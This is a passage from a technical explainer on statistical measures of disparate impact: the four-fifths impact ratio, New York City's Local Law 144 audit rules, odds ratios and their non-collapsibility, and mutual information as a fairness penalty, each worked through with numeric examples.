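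Rescinding the guidelines would leave disparate-impact law in place. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, or end private and state-law claims. Ogletree Deakins adds that employers would lose an officially approved method of showing that a selection procedure is related to the job, but would still have to justify any procedure with a disparate impact. Employers may therefore keep using the 0.8 threshold out of habit, and software may keep applying it, after the regulation that introduced it is rescinded.

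### Counting rejections instead of hires

The mean difference keeps its size whether the analyst counts acceptances or rejections. The impact ratio does not. The ratio of rejection rates is

(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀).

In the hiring example, the ratio of rejection rates is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. We can therefore describe the same 200 decisions by saying either that protected applicants were a third less likely to be hired or that they were 50% more likely to be rejected.

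Here 1.5 is the reciprocal of 0.67 only because the two hiring rates add up to 100%. Watkins and colleagues point out that the two ratios differ in general, but a later passage in their paper treats them as reciprocals. Suppose that 98% of one group and 96% of another pass a safety check. The ratio of pass rates is 0.98, close to equality, while the ratio of failure rates is 2. Software that accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 would approve the first and flag the second.

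The Guidelines avoid the ambiguity by specifying selection rates. Outside hiring, the analyst has to decide which outcome to count and report that decision with the result. An accidental choice is most likely when a file records the unfavourable outcome as 1, as credit data often do with defaults. A program that treats 1 as the favourable value will compute the wrong ratio without warning. Where the unfavourable outcome is rare but serious, such as detention or the loss of a benefit, the ratio of unfavourable rates usually shows the disparity more clearly, because almost everyone in both groups receives the favourable outcome and the ratio of favourable rates is therefore close to 1.

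### From decisions to scores: New York's Local Law 144

Many hiring tools produce scores instead of decisions, and a score has no selection rate. New York City faced this problem when it wrote the detailed rules for Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021 and which took effect in July 2023. The law prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

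For tools that select candidates or sort them into classes, the *Bias Audit* section of New York City's rules requires a selection rate and an impact ratio for each category of sex, each category of race and ethnicity, and each combination of the two. As in the Guidelines, the denominator is the highest selection rate among the categories. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 can comply as long as the employer publishes the figure.

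For tools that score candidates, the first draft of the city's rule defined the impact ratio as a group's average score divided by the highest group average. The final rule, adopted in April 2023, uses each group's "scoring rate" instead, which is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

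### Why a ratio of averages needs a true zero

The first version works only if a score of zero means none of what the score measures. Salaries and waiting times have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one group waits twice as long as another. Most test scores have no true zero. Their designers choose where the scale begins, and the ratio changes with that choice.

A credit score might run from 300 to 850, with an average of 700 in one group and 600 in another. The ratio of averages is 0.86, which is above four-fifths. If the company subtracts 300 from every score to start the scale at 0, the averages become 400 and 300 and the ratio falls to 0.75, although the ranking of borrowers and the 100-point gap are unchanged. Adding 1,000 points to every original score would instead raise the ratio to 0.94. Some models also produce negative scores, and group averages of 1 and −1 give a ratio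 of −1, which has no sensible interpretation.

The final version avoids this defect because adding a constant to every score moves the median by the same amount, so the same people stay above it. This is also true of any other change to the scale that keeps everyone in the same order. The drawback is that the measure uses only whether each person's score is above the median.

Tied scores can make even that fact ambiguous. In the loans example, the general group pays 5% and the protected group pays 3% or 7%, so the median interest rate is 5%. Lower interest rates are better, so paying less than 5% counts as scoring above the median. Half the protected group does so and nobody in the general group does, which gives the general group a ratio of 0. If the analyst also counts people exactly at the median, everyone in the general group qualifies and only half the protected group does, so the protected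 group now has the lower qualifying rate, with a ratio of 0.5. The ratio of averages is 1, because both groups pay 5% on average.

The city's rule counts scores above the median, while the formula in Filippi, Zannone and colleagues' *Local Law 144* (2023) counts scores at or above it. The two versions give nearly the same result when scores are finely graded, because few candidates tie. They can differ more with a five-star rating, where a large share of candidates may score exactly the median.

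### The "culture fit" example

The city's rule illustrates the calculation with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The table below gives some of the tool's results. The rule prints each group's rate but not the number of people who scored above the median, which is the rate multiplied by the group's size.

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
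|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 50 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 34 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 18 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 24 | 10 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 15 | 37.5% | 0.58 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 12 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 3 | 25% | 0.33 |

The impact ratio for women is 44.7 / 54.3 = 0.82. Half of the 168 applicants, 84, score above the median, as always happens when nobody ties at the median, so one group can gain a place above it only if another loses one. If a woman just above the median swapped scores with a man just below it, the counts above the median would become 33 women and 51 men. The ratio would drop from 0.82 to 0.78, which would reverse the conclusion under the four-fifths rule.

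Comparing only men with women would also miss the largest disparities. Asian women have a third of the scoring rate of Hispanic men, but this figure depends on just three of the 12 Asian women. The denominator, which is the highest group's rate, can also depend on a few people. One group left out of the table above, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, has only four members. Three of them score above the median, so the group shares the top rate of 75% with Hispanic men. If the fourth man had also scored above it, in place of someone from another group, the top rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Asian women would have fallen to 0.25 even if their own scores had not changed. The rule allows auditors to leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4% of the 168 people.

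### What a single cut-off misses

Filippi and colleagues at Holistic AI, a London company, argue that neither of the city's versions can reliably detect bias in scores. In their simplest example, two groups have normal (bell-curve) score distributions, both centred on 50 but with different spreads. The averages are equal, so the first version gives 1. Half of each group lies above the common median, so the second version also gives 1, however much the spreads differ.

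An employer that uses a different cut-off will not treat the groups equally. In one setting of the example, the standard deviation is 6 in the first group and 14 in the second.

| Lowest score accepted | First group accepted | Second group accepted | Lower rate divided by higher | Group with the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 88% | 69% | 0.79 | second |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | neither |
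| 57 | 12% | 31% | 0.39 | first |

A low cut-off works against the widely spread group, because more of its members have very low scores, and a high cut-off works against the concentrated group, because fewer of its members have very high scores. The gap is 19 percentage points at both cut-offs, but the ratio is 0.79 at 43 and 0.39 at 57, where the employer accepts few people. Since the distributions are symmetrical, each group's acceptance rate at 57 equals its rejection rate at 43, so this is another case of the ratio depending on which outcome the analyst counts.

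In another of their examples, the lower halves of the two groups have the same scores, but the upper half of the first group centres on 70 and that of the second on 80. The averages are about 50 and 55, a ratio of 0.91, and the scoring rates are almost equal. An employer that interviews only the highest scorers would still take most of them from the second group.

To cover every cut-off, Filippi and colleagues first define an impact ratio for each possible share of rejected candidates. If the employer rejects a proportion p of all candidates, the cut-off is the score Q(p) that separates them from the rest. The ratio for group i is

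BinDIᵢ(p) = P(score ≥ Q(p) | group i) / maxⱼ P(score ≥ Q(p) | group j).

The city's final version is this ratio at p = 0.5. Their two alternatives combine the ratios for all values of p:

AucDIᵢ = ∫₀¹ BinDIᵢ(p) π(p) dp

PfDIᵢ = ∫₀¹ 1[BinDIᵢ(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp

AucDI is the average ratio over all cut-offs. PfDI is the share of cut-offs at which the group satisfies the four-fifths rule, because the expression in square brackets counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The function π(p) gives more weight to the rejection rates that the employer is more likely to use. If nothing is known about which rates are more likely, π(p) = 1 for all p. The name AucDI refers to the area under a curve of impact ratios, not to the AUC of the previous section, which compares the ranks of two groups.

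A simple example shows how the four measures differ. Suppose two groups are equally large, with the general group's scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the protected group's from 0 to 80.

- The averages are 50 and 40, so the ratio of averages is 0.80.
- The median of the whole sample is 44.4. It leaves 55.6% of the general group and 44.4% of the protected group above it, so the city's final version also gives 0.80.
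- The ratio falls steadily as the cut-off rises and reaches 0 at a score of 80. Its average over all cut-offs, AucDI, is 0.67.
- The ratio is at least 0.8 only while the employer rejects no more than half the candidates, so PfDI is 0.50.

Both of the city's versions of the impact ratio give this tool exactly 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Yet an employer that selected the top tenth of candidates would select no protected applicants. If the auditor knew that the employer rejects nine out of ten candidates, all the weight in π(p) would belong at p = 0.9, and AucDI would be 0.

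### Scores and real cut-offs

Filippi and colleagues also tested the measures on data from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and passed those who scored at least 50. The data covered 77,460 candidates with known gender and ethnicity. For each of the 20 combinations of model and attribute, the researchers compared the impact ratio at the median with the ratio at the company's real cut-off, using 0.8 as the threshold for both.

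The two disagreed about at least one group in four settings, all involving ethnicity. In three of these, only the real cut-off produced a ratio below 0.8. The table lists the group concerned in each case.

| Model and group | Ratio of averages | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.50 |
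| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.65 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.66 |

The disagreements for models 3 and 5 are stronger evidence than the one for model 1, where the two ratios differ by only 0.014 and happen to fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For models 3 and 5, the ratio drops by about a tenth between the median and the cut-off that decided people's applications. The ratio of averages stays well above 0.8 in all four cases. For Black candidates in model 3, it is 0.841 and does not show a disparity that the median version shows at 0.719.

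The alternatives do not solve the problem either. For models 3 and 5, AucDI is 0.83 and 0.84, so an auditor who used it with the suggested threshold of 0.8 would have missed the same disparities as the city's rule. PfDI is below 0.8 in all four cases, so it also flags model 2, where the company's actual decisions gave Asian candidates a ratio of 0.91. Filippi and colleagues acknowledge that PfDI raises more flags than the other measures, and they recommend treating scores as yes-or-no decisions when the real cut-off is known. That is the best solution wherever an employer uses a fixed cut-off. The alternatives are more useful to a vendor whose customers will each choose their own cut-off.

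### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), studied how Local Law 144 works in practice. Between July 2023 and November 2024 they collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, which they believe were all the publicly available audits. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public repository, and some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

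The collection is unlikely to represent hiring tools in general. It includes audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation.

Wright and colleagues, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, found 13 audits with 386 impact ratios, or about 30 per audit. Of these ratios, 96% were above 0.8 and so consistent with the four-fifths rule. The other 4% is about 15 ratios, more than one per audit on average. A tool can therefore meet the threshold for nearly every group in its audit and still have one group well below it. With so many small groups, some low ratios will also arise by chance.

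The city's rule requires auditors to report how many people had an unknown sex, race or ethnicity, but excludes them from the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues found that the audited tools could often violate the four-fifths rule once they accounted for people missing from the data.

The "culture fit" example shows how this can happen. Its note mentions 15 people with an unknown category, in addition to the 168 in the table. Suppose that all 15 were women and that the median stayed the same. If none of them scored above it, the scoring rate for women would be 34 out of 91, or 37.4%, and the ratio would fall from 0.82 to 0.69. If all of them scored above it, the ratio would rise to 0.99. These are extreme assumptions, but readers can't tell from the published 0.82 where in that range the true ratio lies. Applicants who decline to state their sex or ethnicity may well differ from those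 who do.

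## Odds ratio: comparing odds instead of rates

The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p / (1 − p). In *Odds Ratios*, Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski give the example of patients with a 0.3 probability of dying, whose odds of dying are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. The odds are close to the probability when the probability is small (0.05 gives odds of 0.053) but much larger than it when the probability is high (0.9 gives odds of 9).

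The odds ratio divides the general group's odds of the favourable outcome by the protected group's:

OR = [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

In the hiring example, the odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 for the general group and 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 for the protected group, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The ratio is 1 when the rates are equal, has no upper limit, and falls towards 0 as the advantage shifts to the protected group. Medical papers often invert the ratio, as Žliobaitė's table of limits does.

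An odds ratio of 2.25 does not mean that general applicants were 2.25 times as likely to be hired. They were 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 times as likely. Rearranging the formula shows how the two figures are related:

OR = (p₀ / p₁) × (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)

The odds ratio is the ratio of hiring rates multiplied by the inverse ratio of rejection rates. Here both are 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Whenever the groups' rates differ, both factors are above 1 or both are below 1, so the odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of hiring rates. If the favourable outcome is rare, the second factor is close to 1 and the two measures are nearly equal. For example, hiring rates of 6% and 4% give a ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 1.53.

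### A misread odds ratio

The confusion can be serious when the outcome is common. In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) showed 720 physicians recorded interviews in which actors of different races and sexes played patients with chest pain, following the same scripts. Each physician decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization, a test in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart. The physicians referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. They also referred 90.6% of the white patients and 84.7% of the black patients.

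Schulman and colleagues divided the protected group's odds of referral by the general group's and reported an odds ratio of 0.6 for women and for black patients. Dividing the other way would give about 1.7. The ratio of referral rates is 0.93, but the trade article *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999) reported that women received 60% of the referrals given to men, and that black women received 40% of those given to white men.

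Press reports that black women were "40% less likely" to be referred led to White House meetings and talk of congressional hearings, according to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*. The 40% came from an odds ratio of 0.4. Black men and white women had about the same odds of referral as white men, so black women accounted for the whole gap. The published averages imply that physicians referred about 79% of black women and 91% of everyone else. In July 1999 the researchers conceded that the odds ratios had probably caused confusion, and the journal's editors accepted responsibility for the overstatement.

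The small gap in referral rates can mislead in the other direction. On the same figures, about 21% of black women went without a referral, compared with 9% of the other patients, so they were more than twice as likely to miss a test that many doctors consider vital. The odds ratio is the ratio of referral rates divided by the ratio of non-referral rates, so it reflects both, but a reader can't recover either one from it alone.

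### Swapping outcomes and sampling by outcome

The odds ratio has two properties that the impact ratio lacks, and both are easiest to prove from the four counts. Let a and b be the numbers of general applicants hired and rejected, and c and d the corresponding numbers of protected applicants. The group sizes cancel, which leaves

OR = (a × d) / (b × c).

In the hiring example, the odds ratio is (60 × 60) / (40 × 40) = 2.25. If an analyst counts rejections instead of hires, a swaps with b and c with d, so the result is (b × c) / (a × d), or 1/OR, which is 0.44. Both values describe the same disparity, because each is the reciprocal of the other. The ratio of rates lacks this property, as the safety check with pass rates of 98% and 96% showed. For that check, the odds ratio with the first group on top is 2.04 for passing and 0.49 for failing, which are exact reciprocals.

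The second property is that the odds ratio stays the same if the employer keeps a larger share of the files for one outcome or for one group. Suppose it keeps k times as large a share of successful applicants' files as of rejected applicants' files. Then a and c are both k times too large relative to b and d, and k cancels. If it keeps a larger share of one group's files, a and b are both too large by the same factor, which also cancels. The table shows the hiring example with four ways of keeping records.

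| Files kept | General: hired, rejected | Protected: hired, rejected | Mean difference | Impact ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| Half of the general group's, all of the protected group's | 30, 20 | 40, 60 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| All hired, a quarter of the rejected | 60, 10 | 40, 15 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 2.25 |
| All hired, a quarter of the general and a third of the protected rejected | 60, 10 | 40, 20 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 3.00 |

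Losing half of one group's files doesn't change any of the three measures, because each compares rates or odds calculated within each group. Losing rejected files changes the mean difference and the impact ratio but not the odds ratio. An auditor who didn't know that rejected files were missing would compute an impact ratio of 0.85 and conclude that the employer satisfied the four-fifths rule.

Epidemiologists rely on this property in case-control studies, which recruit people who have a disease and a separate sample of people who don't. This is far cheaper than following a whole population until a few people fall ill. The researchers decide how many people of each kind to recruit, so the share of sick people in the data is arbitrary. The odds ratio doesn't depend on that share, which *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) gives as the main reason for its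 use with such data. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) notes that the average difference and the average ratio of rates can't be determined under this kind of sampling without further information.

The protection fails if group and outcome jointly affect which records survive, as in the last row of the table. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, set out the exact relation. If s with a subscript is the share of each kind of record that survives, then

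OR in the sample = true OR × (s_a × s_d) / (s_b × s_c).

In the last row the factor is (1 × 1/3) / (1/4 × 1) = 1.33, and 2.25 × 1.33 = 3. An auditor will seldom know these shares but may have partial information about them. Jiang and Ding prove that the sample understates the true odds ratio if being in the general group and being hired each make a record more likely to remain in the sample, provided the two effects do not reinforce each other. They apply the result to a case-control study of sudden infant death, where the odds ratio for mothers' use of antibiotics in pregnancy was 1.42. If antibiotic use and infant death both made families more likely to be in the study, without reinforcing each other, the true value is at least 1.42.

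### Logistic regression and numeric attributes

Žliobaitė attributes the popularity of the odds ratio to its link with logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The model assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds is a straight-line function of the predictor x:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α + βx

Let x be 1 for the general group and 0 for the protected group. In the hiring example, the log-odds are 0.405 for the general group and −0.405 for the protected group, so β = 0.811. Exponentiating a difference of logarithms gives a ratio, so the odds ratio is e^0.811 = 2.25.

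The same formula also works for a numeric attribute, although Žliobaitė's table leaves the odds ratio's cell for numeric attributes empty. If x is age in years, e^β is the odds ratio for one additional year and e^(10β) is the odds ratio for ten. If β = −0.05 for a lender's approvals, ten more years multiply the odds of approval by e^−0.5 = 0.61. An applicant with an 80% chance at age 30 would have a 71% chance at 40 and a 60% chance at 50. The chance falls by 9 points in the first decade and 11 in the second, but the odds fall by 39% in both. The analyst doesn't have to choose an age at which people become "old", so there is no cut-off to manipulate.

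For a numeric attribute, the odds ratio assumes a straight-line relationship, so it can miss a curved one. In the age example, customers aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 pay 8%, 6%, 5%, 6% and 8%. If a cheap loan is one with a rate of 6% or less, everyone aged 30, 40 or 50 has one and nobody aged 20 or 60 does. The best-fitting line is flat, so the odds ratio per ten years is 1, even though age completely determines who gets a cheap loan.

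*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) had language models make yes-or-no decisions about fictional people, on matters such as loans and visas, and fitted a regression to the log-odds of "yes". The regression treated race and gender as categories and age as a number with a single slope. *Compared to What?* (2026) used 70 of these scenarios and estimated each age separately, against a reference age of 60. In the larger of its two models, the log-odds were 0.06 higher at age 20 than at 60, and 0.72 lower at age 100. A single slope through those two ends would imply that the odds fall by about 9% every ten years, but almost all of the net fall comes after 60, and the log-odds did not fall steadily across the ages in between. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so they are weak evidence of a real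 pattern by age, but they do show how a single slope can hide uneven changes between ages.

### Ordinal and numeric outcomes

The proportional-odds model extends the odds ratio to ordinal outcomes. It splits the outcome at every possible point and assumes that the odds ratio is the same at each. Suppose a bank gives 36% of the general group gold status, 24% silver and 40% bronze, and gives the protected group 20% gold, 20% silver and 60% bronze. The rates are 36% and 20% for gold, and 60% and 40% for silver or better. The odds ratio is 2.25 in both cases, so one number describes both splits, and the analyst doesn't have to decide how much better gold is than silver.

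In real data, the odds ratio is rarely the same at every cutoff. If the protected group had 10% gold and 30% silver, the odds ratio would be 5.06 for gold and still 2.25 for silver or better. The model would give a single value in between and hide that the disparity is greatest at the top, so it is sensible to compute the separate odds ratios first. The model is common in survey research. *It is Giving Major Satisfaction* (2024), for example, uses it to relate software practitioners' job satisfaction to how fair they think their workplace is, and reports the results as odds ratios.

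The odds ratio requires splitting a numeric outcome into two classes, and it is very sensitive to a badly chosen threshold. In the loans example, where everyone in the general group pays 5%, the odds ratio for getting a cheap loan is 0 if "cheap" means 4% or less and infinite if it means 6% or less.

### The same value in every stratum, another overall

Suppose an employer considers highly qualified and less qualified applicants, and each group contains equal numbers of both.

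| Applicants | General group hired | Protected group hired | Mean difference | Impact ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly qualified | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.00 |
| Less qualified | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| All | 65% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.54 | 3.45 |

The odds ratio is 4 among highly qualified applicants and 4 among less qualified applicants, but 3.45 among all applicants. The two groups have the same mix of qualifications, so qualifications explain none of the disparity, and there is no sampling error. Statisticians call a measure collapsible if, when the groups have the same mix, its overall value is an average of its values in the strata. Unlike the mean difference, the odds ratio is not collapsible.

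This happens because odds grow faster and faster as a rate approaches 100%. The general group's odds are 4 among the highly qualified and 1 among the less qualified, an average of 2.5. But its overall rate is 65%, which gives odds of only 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86, or 74% of that average. The protected group's odds are 1 and 0.25, an average of 0.625, and its overall odds are 0.54, or 86% of the average. Combining the strata reduces the general group's odds proportionally more because its rates are higher, so the ratio between the groups shrinks.

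The impact ratio also differs between strata, but its overall value of 0.54 is a weighted average of the strata's values, 0.63 and 0.40, with weights proportional to the general group's hires in each stratum. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, give such weights for differences and ratios of rates, and show that no general weights of this kind exist for the odds ratio. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) constructs a population in which the overall odds ratio lies outside the range of the two subgroups' values and differs from them by a factor of almost two.

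According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), a paper on the geometry of these measures, non-collapsibility pulls the overall odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, so it can't make a disadvantaged group look favoured. It also can't create a disparity, because if the odds ratio is 1 in every stratum and the groups have the same mix of strata, the overall odds ratio is also 1. A second paper with the same main title, *Rothman diagrams* (2025), adds that the shift is small unless the stratifying characteristic strongly predicts the outcome and the odds ratio within the strata is far from 1.

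### The dispute in epidemiology

Critics and defenders of the odds ratio agree about the arithmetic, but critics think it makes the odds ratio unfit as a summary. *Noncollapsibility, confounding, and sparse-data bias. Part 2* (2021) argues that a group's odds don't represent a simple average over its members, and that taking a ratio of odds amplifies the problem. *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models* (2018) concludes that there is "no single odds ratio", because the value depends on which other variables are in the model. It advises against comparing odds ratios between studies of different populations or between models with different variables, and prefers average differences in probability except in case-control studies. "Requiem for odds ratios", one of Health Services Research's *Featured Articles*, goes further and calls for an end to reporting them in most research. The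 journal discourages authors from using them outside case-control studies.

*Making apples from oranges* describes a randomised trial in which treatment multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by 10, while another characteristic moves the log-odds anywhere from −10 to 10. Leaving that characteristic out of the model reduces the odds ratio from 10 to about 1.6. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) object that such examples depend on unlikely, extreme relationships and don't show how large the effect usually is. The objection is fair here, because log-odds of −10 and 10 correspond to chances of roughly 1 in 22,000 and 21,999 in 22,000, and few things about a patient or a job applicant matter that much. It is weaker against the drop from 4 to 3.45, which needed only a qualification that raises hiring rates by 30 points.

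Other defenders dispute that the property is a defect. *Noncollapsibility of the odds ratio unraveled* (2023) calls it a useful characteristic that can help in analysing data. *Measures and models for causal inference in cross-sectional studies* answers the complaint that odds ratios diverge from ratios of rates when outcomes are common, arguing that the divergence doesn't show which of the two is the right measure. It adds that under certain conditions the odds ratio in a one-time survey estimates how much faster one group develops a disease than another. These conditions, which include a stable population and equal duration of illness in both groups, have no obvious counterpart in hiring or lending.

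*Collapsibility in case-control studies* shows that whether the odds ratio is collapsible in these studies depends on how the researchers chose the comparison sample. In the hiring example, suppose an auditor compares the people hired with a sample of all applicants instead of a sample of rejected applicants. The hires split 60 to 40 between the groups and the applicants split evenly, so the calculation gives (60/40) / (50/50) = 1.5. This is calculated like an odds ratio but equals the ratio of hiring rates, which is collapsible, so it is collapsible too.

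In a study of discrimination, 4 and 3.45 are both correct answers. The 4 means that a protected applicant at either qualification level has a quarter of the odds of an equally qualified general applicant, which matters to someone asking about their own case. The 3.45 describes the outcome for the groups as a whole, as an absolute measure is meant to.

### Comparing adjusted with unadjusted disparities

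It is a mistake to treat the difference between the two odds ratios as a finding. Analysts often run a logistic regression with the protected attribute alone, then add qualifications and see how far the coefficient moves. In the example, the groups are equally qualified, yet the odds ratio rises from 3.45 to 4. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the protected group's superior qualifications had been masking part of the discrimination. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) warns that such a change can combine non-collapsibility with a real difference in the mix of people and with odds ratios that vary between strata.

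These influences can also cancel. If the hiring rates in each stratum stay the same, but 60% of the general group is highly qualified while the protected group stays at 50%, the general group's overall hiring rate rises to 68% and the protected group's remains 35%.

| Measure | Unadjusted | Adjusted for qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Odds ratio within strata | 3.95 | 4.00 |
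| Odds ratio after giving both groups the same half-and-half mix | 3.95 | 3.45 |

Measured by the mean difference, the general group's better qualifications account for 0.03 of the gap, or about a tenth. But adjusting for qualifications with the usual regression slightly raises the odds ratio, from 3.95 to 4.00, as if they explained none of the gap.

The last row shows a remedy that keeps the odds ratio. The analyst first works out what each group's overall hiring rate would be if both had the same mix of qualifications, here 65% and 35%, then computes the odds ratio from those rates. Karlson and Jann (2023), in *Marginal Odds Ratios*, recommend this kind of odds ratio to sociologists because, unlike the ordinary one, it doesn't shift arbitrarily with the variables left out of the model. *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* suggests obtaining it by weighting the data, and distinguishes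 this approach from the widely used KHB method, which compares adjusted and unadjusted odds ratios that both apply within strata. Either comparison is legitimate because it compares odds ratios of the same kind.

The distinction also matters for tests of language models. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) measures race and gender gaps by averaging the difference in log-odds across 70 decision scenarios. If there were only two scenarios, and two groups had approval rates of 80% and 50% in one and 50% and 20% in the other, this method would give an average difference of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which is an odds ratio of 4. An auditor who first averaged each group's approval rates across scenarios would get 65% and 35%, which is an odds ratio of 3.45.

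## Mutual information: how much the protected attribute tells about the outcome

Mutual information comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about an outcome Y is its entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of people who receive outcome y and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. If everyone receives the same outcome, the entropy is 0. A yes-or-no outcome has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally common, and less when one is more common than the other.

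Mutual information is the average fall in entropy when someone learns the protected attribute A:

I = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

The last term is the average entropy within the groups, weighted by group size. In the hiring example, the calculation has three steps.

1. The employer hires 100 of the 200 applicants, so H(Y) = 1 bit.
2. It hires 60% of the general group, which leaves an entropy of −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits. In the protected group the two shares change places, so the entropy is again 0.971.
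3. The difference is I = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits.

Knowing an applicant's group therefore removes about 3% of the uncertainty about whether that applicant got a job. The same figure holds in reverse, because knowing the decision removes 0.029 bits of uncertainty about the applicant's group. An equivalent formula shows why:

I = Σ p(a, y) log₂ [p(a, y) / (p(a) p(y))].

Mutual information compares the actual share of each combination of group and outcome with its share under independence. Successful general applicants and rejected protected applicants each make up 30% of all applicants, instead of the expected 25%. Each of these combinations contributes 0.30 × log₂ 1.2 = 0.079 bits. Rejected general applicants and successful protected applicants each make up 20% and contribute 0.20 × log₂ 0.8 = −0.064 bits. The mutual information is the sum of all four contributions, 0.029 bits.

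Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the hiring figure is 0.020 nats. A published value without a unit is therefore hard to interpret.

### The prejudice index

Kamishima and colleagues introduced mutual information to the fairness literature as the "prejudice index". *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls the same formula "indirect prejudice". According to *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021), a high value means the protected attribute is a good predictor of the outcome. In the hiring example it is a weak predictor. Guessing "hired" for every general applicant and "rejected" for every protected applicant would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

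Kamishima and colleagues used the index mainly to train models. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. Their method, the prejudice remover, adds to that error a constant times the mutual information between predictions and attribute, and minimises the sum. A larger constant makes the predictions more independent of the attribute but leads to more errors. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) notes that they had to simplify the expression to make it computable, and that the method improved fairness by their definition but reduced accuracy.

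The idea is still in use. The version in the AIF360 toolkit works only with logistic regression and a binary attribute, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on such methods. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the penalty among five common ones before proposing an alternative. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) extends the penalty to many groups and to outcomes with more than two classes. In one of its experiments, a model labels people's hair in photographs as blond, brown or black. The strongest penalty reduced the mutual information between the label and the person's group by 96% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.1%. Mutual information can be calculated here even though this isn't discrimination by Žliobaitė's polarity requirement, since no hair colour is a better result than another.

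### Why it takes any variable and misses no dependence

Mutual information depends only on the probabilities of values. The analyst doesn't have to average outcomes, rank them or choose two groups to compare, so the measure works for ethnic categories, customer tiers and ages. For numeric variables, integrals over probability densities replace the sums in the formula.

Mutual information is also zero only under independence. To see this, rewrite it as a weighted average over the groups:

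I = Σ p(a) D(a), where D(a) = Σ p(y | a) log₂ [p(y | a) / p(y)].

D(a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outcomes in group a departs from that of the whole population. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. A departure in one group therefore can't cancel a departure in another, the way the discounts and surcharges cancelled in the mean difference. Monnier and colleagues prove that if the mutual information between a model's predictions and the protected attribute is 0, every group has the same distribution of predictions.

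In the loans example (5% for the general group, 3% or 7% for the protected group), an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about a borrower's group before seeing the rate and none afterwards. The mutual information I is therefore 1 bit, even though the mean difference was 0 and the AUC was 0.5.

In the age example, two-fifths of customers pay 8%, two-fifths pay 6% and one-fifth pay 5%. The entropy of the rate is 2 × 0.4 × 1.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.52 bits. Age determines the rate exactly, so no uncertainty remains once age is known, and I = 1.52 bits. The calculation doesn't require a cutoff, and the result isn't affected by the rate falling and then rising with age.

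### What the number leaves out

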